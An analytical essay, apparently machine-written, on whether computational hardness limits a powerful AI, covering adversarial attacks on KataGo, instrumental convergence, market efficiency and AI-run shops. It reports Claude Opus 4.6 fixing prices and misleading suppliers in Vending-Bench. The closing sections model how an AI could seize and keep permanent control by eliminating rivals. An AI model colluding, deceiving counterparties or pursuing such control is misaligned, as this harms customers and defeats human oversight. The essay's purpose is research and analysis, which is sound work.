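In the discussion with Gwern around 2016, lazygraduatestudent used cryptography to show that a superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent. People could keep messages secret from it if they understood the stakes and used simple enough devices. The student blamed the poor security of existing software on how people had set up computers, not on any mathematical weakness. A person could therefore defeat a superintelligence at one task, whereas no chimpanzee could design a cipher that people couldn't break.

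Gwern answered that an attacker doesn't have to break the cipher. A message is readable before its sender encrypts it and after its recipient decrypts it, and a real device may not do exactly what the mathematics assumes. He asked what use encryption is if an attacker can bypass it.

The student replied with a thought experiment in which two people build new machines that contain only a text editor and a cipher, and connect them with a wire. An eavesdropper must either break the cipher or get physical access to a machine. The defenders therefore know what they have to prevent, and an AI that needs physical access isn't omnipotent. Gwern compared this to knowing that you make money on the stock market by buying low and selling high, because knowing what to prevent is a long way from preventing it.

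They were right about different goals. Breaking the cipher is an unavoidable subproblem for an attacker who wants to recover a message from the encrypted text alone, and a sound cipher stops any such attacker. But it is only one way to learn what the message says. The student's machine is meant to remove the other routes one by one, until every remaining route requires breaking the cipher. If this works, the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them.

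But closing every way round the cipher is a guarantee goal for the defenders. They choose which cipher the attacker meets, while the attacker chooses where to test the defences. An AI would have the same advantages and disadvantages in either position, so cryptography protects its secrets from people as well as people's secrets from it.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

The best-studied contest between a capable agent and an opponent that looks for its weaknesses is in Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. By 2022, the strongest publicly available program was KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself and was far stronger than any human professional in ordinary games.

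In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see how KataGo would respond, but it couldn't inspect the network's internal settings. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

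The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computer programs use. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

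They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware.

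The adversary wasn't a good Go player. It beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to amateurs. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He could win even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Wang and colleagues observe that KataGo must have had some weak spots, because perfect play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. But intractability doesn't explain this weakness, since even amateurs can see that a ring of stones is in danger. These positions are hard only for programs that have learned to judge them badly. An opponent therefore needs only to find a problem that this agent gets wrong, even if others can solve it easily.

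### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded quickly, and from December 2022 they started a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired program, it won 47% of games with a slightly different form of the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair over a longer period, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. In the other, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the network design the leading programs shared. New adversaries beat all three. The table gives the win rates of variants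 of the ring attack, including some from Wang and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
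| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Adversaries could still exploit the weakness after every repair, though the rows don't allow a fair comparison of the defences because the adversaries had different amounts of training. Adversaries also found a second weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. The adversary that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, after training with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

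The nine-round experiment suggests why repair is difficult. The final version of KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries, so it had learned from each attack. But it still lost to the ninth, and a separately trained adversary with under 5% as much training as KataGo beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. To a human player, the variants of the attack are nearly the same and equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against the particular shapes it had met, but not that rings are vulnerable in general.

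Some of these results are encouraging for defenders. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might be a full defence. The repairs also meant that attacks took more resources. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Other training methods might do better, because playing only against a copy of itself may leave a program with gaps that neither copy exploits.

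These experiments date from 2022–2024, so they don't establish how well today's programs would resist such opponents. Later research has continued to look for such failures using less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a strong agent does badly, without training an adversary.

### What a strong record is worth

KataGo's trouble with rings hadn't mattered before 2022 because hardly anyone was trying to exploit it. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses, so its record looked like excellent evidence of reliability. But in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, recalls that the problem first came to light in 2020 or 2021 and that other leading programs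 shared it.

The same selection effect occurs here with a different filter. KataGo's record consisted of games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, which rarely leads to the positions KataGo misjudged. The record was a fair guide to more games of that kind, but a bad guide to games against someone who would play badly in exactly the way that made KataGo play worse.

The route-choice reply relies on our record being a fair sample, which it can't be when an opponent chooses some of the instances. How biased the record is depends on how freely the opponent can test the agent. The Go adversaries could practise without limit against a fixed copy of their target. An agent that keeps changing, or that rivals can't copy and test in private, would be harder to exploit. Even so, the ring trick sometimes worked against programs the adversary had never trained against, winning 6.1% of games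 against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but an amateur-level player would normally expect to win none.

### When being better is enough

Hardness also limits opponents. An opponent who wants the worst instance for an agent may have to solve a hard problem to find it, and a perfect opponent at Go would have to solve Go. But an opponent may only need better heuristics than the agent's, as Aaronson said of robots and people.

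lazygraduatestudent accepted this from the start. Working out who would win from a random Go position with perfect play might be beyond a quantum computer the size of a galaxy, but an AI needn't do it to win, because people can't do it either. Gwern agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument was incomplete. If neither side can solve the problem, they might simply be equal, which is what Naam's argument needs. To refute him, we have to show that one side can be much better than the other while both are far from perfect.

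A chess program can reliably beat the best human players even though neither side plays perfectly and nobody knows what perfect chess would look like. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

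Small advantages can also accumulate within a single contest. Suppose one player has a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each move and the other has a 2% chance. Over 100 moves, the first avoids serious mistakes 37% of the time and the second 13%. A method that is slightly better at each step can therefore be almost three times as likely to complete a long sequence.

Another participant in the discussion concluded that an AI's power would never depend entirely on solving an impossible mathematical problem, because it would come from being more powerful than people. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that hard problems make contests even, but it is less secure as a prediction that the more capable side will win, for several reasons.

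In the simplest case, hardness may limit only one side. Two Go players face the same game, but in cryptography someone with the key can decrypt a message in moments, while an eavesdropper without it has to solve a hard problem. The eavesdropper might be far more intelligent and still fail. Being better at solving hard problems helps only if it makes enough difference on the particular problem the weaker side has set.

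KataGo's defeats suggest another reason. A rating describes a player's strength with one number, on the assumption that someone who beats strong players will also beat weak ones. That is usually accurate enough for chess tournaments, but it fails when a weak player has found a specific flaw. A general advantage therefore isn't enough if opponents can find flaws faster than the agent can repair them. Random choices sometimes help, as they do in Quicksort. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random can't lose on average to anyone, but can't win on average either. Programs that beat professional poker players used methods designed to leave opponents little to exploit, though those methods are harder to apply to larger games.

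It also matters whom the agent has to beat. A third participant in the discussion observed that people would face an AI with the help of all their computers. Those computers may include other AIs. This reduces the AI's lead only if people and computers together do better than either would alone, and Gwern notes that by 2018 a human partner no longer made a program any stronger in games like chess and Go.

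Finally, being better than its opponents is enough only if the agent can survive an occasional loss. An agent that wins 99% of its contests will do very well in a league, where the total counts. If a single defeat would end its chances, it probably won't last 100 contests. Komodo could lose a game to Carlsen and still win the match, but an agent with a guarantee goal must never lose a game.

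## Acquiring resources and keeping control

Worries about powerful AI usually depend on the claim that an agent with almost any goal will do better with more resources and more control, and so will try to get them even if no one asks it to. If that is true, acquiring resources and keeping control are the two goals for which it matters most whether an agent can choose its problems. An agent can often choose among many resources, but it has much less choice about how to keep control forever, because its rivals help to decide what it will face.

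### Why so many goals seem to call for resources

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some tendencies, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, an idea now known as *instrumental convergence*. A system can't pursue its goal after it has been switched off, and most goals are easier to achieve with more energy, money or computing power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains why the idea is appealing: if some goals are useful for nearly every further goal, we can predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing what it ultimately wants.

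Omohundro's argument was informal. In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a formal model in which an agent allocates resources among separate regions of its world and gains more by using them. In their model, even an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will usually strip it of resources if they are worth more than the resources used to take them. Tarsney objects that such detailed assumptions about the environment give little support to a claim about agents in general.

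*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, assumes less. Its agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Suppose the agent cares only about which of three states it ends up in, one of which is being switched off. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and in four of them, or two-thirds, the best state requires staying on. If 99 of 100 possible final states require staying on, the share rises to 99%.

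Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent could obtain by acting optimally from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that little argument is given for the step from there to taking everyone's resources. Actions that lead to more power are also not always more likely to be optimal. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is less likely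 to be optimal.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can wander among but never leave. By the counting argument, most agents should now want to enter Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike, the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do. I think this is the hardest objection to answer, because the count depends on how someone chooses to describe the world.

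Thorstad's other main objection is that a resource's usefulness doesn't determine how far an agent will go to get it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who likewise finds a tendency to keep options open, doubts that disempowering humanity would serve that tendency, since it might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

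Tarsney defends a modest version of the claim. If one position lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. But real choices rarely have this structure, because taking one opportunity usually means giving up another. In those cases, the agent may be no more likely to choose the position with more options.

Tarsney's example has three possible outcomes. Going up gives them chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down therefore offers the same lottery as going up, but with the first two outcomes swapped, plus a second lottery. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and one that prefers the second will go down, so an agent with random goals is equally likely to go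 either way. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is real but may not predict much, except about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Options that exist but can't be found

Most of these results assume that planning takes no time or computation. Suppose a vault has a 128-bit code. Some sequence of key presses opens it, so the optimal policy in Turner and colleagues' model enters that sequence immediately. Whatever the vault contains adds to the agent's power, because their definition counts every route that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. A real agent that didn't know the code would have almost no chance of getting in.

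Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same assumption, because their agent picks the best of all the allocations open to it. So does Tarsney, whose agent values each position by the best strategy available from there. His agent can gather information, but doing so uses none of its resources. Omohundro had no formal model, so his argument leaves open how much effort planning takes.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that agents needn't be optimal to have these tendencies. They only need to be *retargetable*, which means roughly that changing their goals would redirect them to different outcomes. An agent that plans badly may therefore still prefer to keep more outcomes within reach. But it has to know which actions lead to which outcomes, and not knowing this is what makes the vault difficult.

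When planning uses up resources, an agent may still want power but be unable to get it. It should also value computing power more and find elaborate schemes less attractive.

Whether an agent can get what it wants depends on the questions from earlier sections, and the answers differ between three cases.

| | An unclaimed resource | Money in a competitive market | Permanent control over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
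| How many routes are there? | Many | Many, but others use up the easy ones | Many, all with one condition in common |
| What is unavoidable? | Reaching and using the resource | Doing something that competitors haven't already done as well | Defeating or preventing every challenge |
| Who chooses the instance? | The agent | The agent and its competitors | Largely the rivals |

### Taking what nobody else has claimed

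The route-choice reply works well for an agent that needs, say, ten megawatts of electricity. The agent can use sunlight, wind or underground heat, and there are thousands of possible sites. If the ground at one site is unstable, the agent loses the price of a survey and tries the next. Its efforts don't make the land harder to build on. Since the electricity is only a means, the agent can also stop at ten megawatts, or find a way to manage with five. It still has to get equipment to the site, but engineers do that routinely.

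However, unclaimed resources are a selected sample too. People have long searched for useful resources and have taken most of those they could use. The rest are often too deep, too remote or too dilute to be worth extracting. An agent with only our abilities would therefore find mostly resources that people had already passed over.

An agent with different abilities might do much better. Aluminium is the most common metal in the earth's crust, but in the mid-19th century it was a luxury because it was hard to extract. In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found a cheap way to extract it with electricity, and ordinary ore became valuable. They needed to find only one tractable route to a metal that was already abundant.

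Whether a resource is contested also depends on how much of it the agent tries to take. An agent that builds ten megawatts of solar panels in an empty desert may not bother anyone, but one that tries to cover the whole desert will come into conflict with owners, neighbours and governments.

### Money that others are also trying to earn

In its weakest form, the *efficient market hypothesis* holds that nobody can consistently make money by studying past prices, because current prices already reflect whatever can be learned from them. Traders have an old joke in which an economist applies similar reasoning to a banknote on the pavement, concluding that it can't be real because somebody would have taken it already.

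*Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2010) argues that market efficiency requires more computation than traders can do. Maymin considers rules for deciding whether to buy based on whether the price rose or fell on each of the last few days. With a window of five days, there are 32 patterns and therefore about 4.3 billion possible rules. But the most profitable rule is easy to find, because the trader can take each pattern separately, add up the price changes that followed it in the past, and buy if the total is positive. A market with only one asset could therefore be efficient even if P and NP differ.

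The difficulty comes from having several assets and a limited budget, because the trader must choose purchases that together cost no more than the budget and earn more than some target. This is the knapsack problem, which involves packing items of different sizes and values into a bag of fixed capacity, and it is NP-complete. Maymin also has to assume that traders consider longer windows as the price history grows, because otherwise the list of patterns would stop growing. He concludes that if P and NP differ, the number of undiscovered profitable patterns will increase with more data.

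This argument relies on worst-case hardness, and Maymin doesn't show that price histories produce hard instances. The knapsack problem is also unusually easy to approximate. Efficient methods can guarantee a selection worth at least 99% of the best one, or any other percentage below 100. Maymin replies to the general point about approximation that rare profitable strategies would still be worth finding even if 99% of strategies failed. That is true, but an approximate answer to a knapsack problem gives up only a small part of the available profit, so it wouldn't miss a large one.

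Traders cannot profit from a pattern that nobody can find, so some economists call a market efficient if traders search until further searching costs more than it earns. Maymin replies that students and hobbyists search without pay. Even if their labour is free, they cannot finish an exponential search, however many of them there are.

His proof of the converse, that an efficient market could solve NP-complete problems, is even weaker. It turns a 3-SAT formula into linked orders to buy and sell, and assumes that the market would find a profitable way to fill them if one existed. Exchanges didn't offer this type of order across different securities. More seriously, a commenter on Quantum Pontiff's *Efficient markets and P vs. NP* pointed out that the orders only create an incentive to solve the formula. By the same reasoning, someone could "program" the market to solve any problem, however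 hard, by offering a prize.

Maymin illustrates his prediction with momentum trading, which means buying shares that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. The strategy lost 6.56% in 1927–1940, when there were few data, then gained 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989. Three periods can't show much, because many other things changed between them. Computers also improved enormously during the last period, which on his theory should have lowered the strategy's returns.

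Still, he cites studies that bear more directly on the route-choice reply. They found that profitable patterns tend to weaken after researchers publish them and traders start to use them. In the example of 1,000 problems, each problem could be a trading opportunity that disappears when somebody solves it. If earlier traders have solved 76 easy problems and one hard one, a newcomer who chooses as cleverly as they did has only 24 easy problems among the remaining 923, or 2.6% instead of the original 10%.

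Competition leaves some gains available, because new products and customers keep appearing and some markets are too complicated for anyone to exploit fully. Hamilton and colleagues describe a result about goods whose value depends on what else the buyer gets, such as radio licences for neighbouring regions. Finding prices that allocate these goods optimally can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods, since buyers may care about every combination, and 30 licences have about a billion combinations. An agent can profit from such a market without finding the ideal allocation if its heuristics are better than the other bidders'.

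### When competitors stop competing

An agent can also try to change the problem by agreeing with its competitors to keep prices high. Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, argues that computational hardness usually prevents this. Cartel members need to know whether a rival has secretly broken the agreement or demand has merely fallen. He shows that distinguishing the two can be NP-hard, and warns that AI may push markets towards collusion by making it easier.

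His title is stronger than his result. To show that collusion fails, he assumes that detecting cheats is hard on nearly all the instances a market produces, which is much stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. He argues that most markets satisfy this assumption, but his evidence is mainly a worst-case construction.

In that construction, all the firms agree to charge the same price, and the model lets each firm see the others' prices. Oddly, this means a firm could catch a cheat by checking prices, without answering the NP-hard question of whether some state of demand explains the quantities sold.

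The experiments Maymin cites also fit his theory less well than he suggests. In one, simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price, and in another, off-the-shelf language models did so without being told to collude. These programs presumably didn't solve large instances of an NP-hard problem, so collusion may not need that much computing power. But the experiments do support his practical worry that capable agents may find ways to avoid competition at their customers' expense.

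### Shops run by language models

Several experiments have put AI agents in charge of small businesses. In Vending-Bench, a simulation published by the company Andon Labs in February 2025, a language model runs a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The best model earned more on average than the one human tester, but every model had some runs that collapsed, often after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. Each task was computationally easy, but the models had trouble doing them all correctly for months of simulated time.

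Andon Labs later added a competitive version, in which several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. The models can end up in price wars, since a customer who buys from one machine doesn't buy from the next. In results published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 responded by organising its competitors into a price-fixing arrangement, which was easier than competing but would be illegal for a real company in most countries. It also misled suppliers to get better terms.

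An agent running a real shop faces customers who look for its weaknesses. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. By December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures had made the business largely profitable. But the same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that journalists testing a similar AI-run vending machine in their newsroom had persuaded it to give its stock away, partly by showing it forged company documents.

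These trials were small, with low stakes, and the models have improved since, but the results fit the distinction between the cases fairly well. The models did best when they faced ordinary demand and could correct their procedures after mistakes, and worst when people were free to invent new tricks.

### Long plans and small advantages

The three cases also differ in how much an agent gains from being somewhat cleverer than everyone else. In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take over it by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps most with short tasks that give quick feedback. They doubt that it helps much in the long run, because the further ahead anyone plans, the more the outcome depends on events that nobody could have foreseen. As evidence, they point out that chief executives tend to be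 clever but not exceptionally so. They also argue that people could use AI tools for the short tasks and keep the long-term decisions for themselves. They would then be at little disadvantage against an AI that made its own long-term plans.

Gwern reads the evidence about people differently, arguing that small differences in ability have large effects on who becomes rich or does important scientific work. He says the range of human ability is narrow in absolute terms. For example, most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. But luck tends to cancel out over a lifetime of decisions, while ability keeps helping. He also points to investing, where an extra 1% a year is worth a lot of money. Over 30 years, money growing at 7% a year ends up about a third larger than money growing at 6%.

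A simple model shows what his argument requires. Suppose each decision gives the cleverer of two rivals an average advantage of 0.1 points, with random variation of about one point either way. After one decision, she has about a 54% chance of being ahead. After 100 independent decisions, her average lead and the typical random variation are both ten points, so her chance is about 84%. After 400, it is about 98%. Her chances improve because her average lead grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

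The 476-point chess rating gap mentioned earlier works in much the same way. The program can use its advantage again in each new position, so its expected score is about 94%. It would do much worse if it had to choose all its moves before the game began.

The two arguments seem to apply to different kinds of task. Barak and Edelman are right about plans that have to be fixed in advance, because a better forecaster of a chaotic system may see only slightly further ahead. Gwern is right about long sequences of decisions with feedback, and a sensible agent will turn the first kind of task into the second by revising its plan as it goes. But his argument doesn't answer their point about tools. If people can use equally good AI for each short decision, the agent has no advantage at each step to accumulate.

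Advantages also accumulate only if the agent keeps them. A trader's edge shrinks when others copy her method, and a very large investor drives up the price of what she buys. So in a market, small advantages can make an agent rich without sustaining the same rate of growth forever.

### Holding control permanently

Keeping control forever is a guarantee goal, because a single successful challenge would defeat it. It is also a contested goal, because rivals decide what the challenges are. An agent may have many ways to hold power, such as force, wealth or making itself indispensable, but whichever it uses, it must defeat or prevent every challenge. Rivals can study its defences, wait until it is weak, and try something else if they fail.

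Turner and colleagues' model leaves most of this out. They write that agents which are optimal on average would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", and that condition is their only treatment of the contest between the agent and the people trying to deactivate it. The rules of their environment are also fixed, so a rival can react to the agent's moves but can't study its strategy and train against it, the way the Go adversaries did with KataGo.

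Compounding no longer helps in the same way, because a single defeat ends the agent's control. An agent with the chess program's 94% chance of winning each contest would have only a 0.2% chance of winning 100 in a row. To have a 99% chance of winning all 100, it would need a 99.99% chance of winning each one. In chess ratings, a 99.99% chance corresponds to a gap of about 1,600 points, compared with 476 for a 94% chance.

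It is mathematically possible for an agent to keep control forever, but only if its yearly risk of losing control falls fast enough that the risks for all years add up to a finite total. A constant yearly risk will eventually end its control. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the agent has a 98% chance of never losing control. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half of 1% in the second year, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the agent is certain to lose control eventually. But it would still have about an 87% chance of keeping control for a million years, which might be long enough for most purposes.

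The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent can reduce the risk faster than its rivals learn to increase it. The obvious way is to leave itself no rivals, which would replace an endless series of contests with one decisive contest. This is the best reply to the claim that the third case is hopeless. Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power also matters here, because an agent close to that point has the most to gain from going further.

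The agent would still have to win the decisive contest, probably at the first attempt and against people who would do almost anything to stop it. Afterwards, it would need helpers to maintain its machines and run its affairs. Helpers capable enough to replace people might also be able to rebel, so the agent would have its own alignment problem. It could use copies of itself, but they may change as they learn, and a flaw that defeats one copy may defeat them all.

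An agent that wants control only as a means may not need to keep it permanently. If it can finish its project in ten years, it needs to keep its rivals out only for that long. Only goals with no end, such as producing as much of something as possible or protecting something forever, require permanent control.

### How people came to dominate other animals

People dominate other species without having solved any NP-hard problem in general, so an AI might dominate people in the same way. Gwern supports this argument with neuron counts. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it is hard to believe it is 284 times as clever. A cat has 760 million and a person 86 billion. Returns to extra neurons seem to diminish throughout this range, yet the last increase was enough for people to remake the planet and drive many other species to extinction.

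This is a good answer to the claim that diminishing returns make intelligence unimportant, but it is less useful for estimating how much power extra intelligence brings. Elephants have 267 billion neurons but little power, and our close relatives the Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out. Our view is also subject to a selection effect, because we belong to the species that came out on top.

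Of the three cases, human dominance most resembles taking an unclaimed resource. Early humans could use fire, stone and wild grasses in ways that no other animal could, and they could choose the easy targets. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated, of which they succeeded with 14. They didn't need to tame zebras, for example, because they had horses. Humans faced some competition for food and territory, as in the second case, but a mammoth couldn't examine a spear and work out a defence. Mammoths could adapt only by evolving over many generations, while hunters could change their methods within one.

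Our control over species that adapt quickly is much less secure. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics within years. Rats in many places have evolved resistance to common poisons, and although people have cleared them from hundreds of islands, they still live in most of the world's cities. Smallpox is an exception. Vaccination had eradicated it by 1980, partly because the virus had no host other than humans. People have had far less success at dominating one another permanently, and every empire that tried has either fallen or had little time to fall. An AI's human rivals would be slower than the AI, but unlike the mammoths, they could study its methods, warn one another and build machines of their own.
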